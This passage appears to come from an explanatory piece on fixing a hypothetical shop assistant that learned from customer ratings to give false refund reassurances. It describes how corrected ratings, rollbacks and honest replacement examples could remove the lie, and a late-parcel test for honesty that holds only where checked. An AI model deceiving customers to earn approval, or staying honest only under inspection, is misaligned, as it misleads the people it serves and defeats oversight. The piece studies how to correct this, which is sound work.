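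The checkers, who can see the records, approve only 2% of the false reassurances and 80% of the honest reports. If their judgements replaced the customers' in conversations about refunds, the model would earn more reward for honesty than for lying, and the gap would be larger than the one that had favoured the lie. By the same simple calculation, one stage of training on the corrected ratings would reduce the number of misled customers from 46 to about 6, even with no further unlearning. Going back to the version from stage 3, before the lie had spread, and resuming from there would be better still.

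The correction has to cover the ratings already collected. If the shop uses a reward model trained on ratings from thousands of grateful customers, that model will keep giving false reassurance a high score until the shop retrains it on corrected judgements.

Deleting the bad examples may not be enough. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), a model trained on ordinary examples and 605 demonstrations of cheating scored 63.5 out of 100 for cheating on new tasks, compared with 20.9 for the original model. Deleting 151 of the demonstrations before training made no difference, but replacing them with honest attempts at the same tasks lowered the score by 21.0 points and improved the quality of the work. The shop could similarly replace each false reassurance that customers liked with an honest, kind reply, such as one that admitted the failure, apologised and started a new refund. The model in that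 experiment learned by imitation, so the result might not fully apply to training on ratings.

Correcting the ratings for refunds could also make the assistant honest only where someone checks, a pattern Roger warned about. To test for this, the developer needs a subject that the corrected ratings don't cover but that it can still check. Sondej thought a test of this kind, with both easy and difficult but possible checks, would be worth building. The shop could use late parcels for this. Only customers would continue to rate those conversations, and the developer would compare the assistant's promises with the courier's records and keep the results out of the training.

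Suppose that after another stage the assistant misleads 4 of 500 customers about refunds but 31 of 500 about parcels. It has learned to be accurate about refunds without becoming more honest in general. The shop should give the checkers the courier's records as well, and keep another verifiable subject, such as warranty claims, for the next test. Where nobody can verify the assistant's statements, leaving customers' approval out of the reward would be safer.
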